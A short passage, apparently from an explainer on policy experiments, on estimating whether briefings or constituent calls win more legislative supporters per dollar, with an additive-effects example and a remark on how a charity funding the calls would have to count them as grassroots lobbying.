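Even if the interaction remained uncertain, researchers could combine the main effects with the cost of each briefing and call to estimate which route wins more supporters for the same money. The routes can be worth combining without reinforcing each other. If briefings and calls each add 10 percentage points to a legislator's chance of supporting the bill, regardless of the other, a legislator who receives both is 20 points more likely to support it. A charity that paid to organise the calls would still have to count the cost as grassroots lobbying, even though the calls were part of an experiment.
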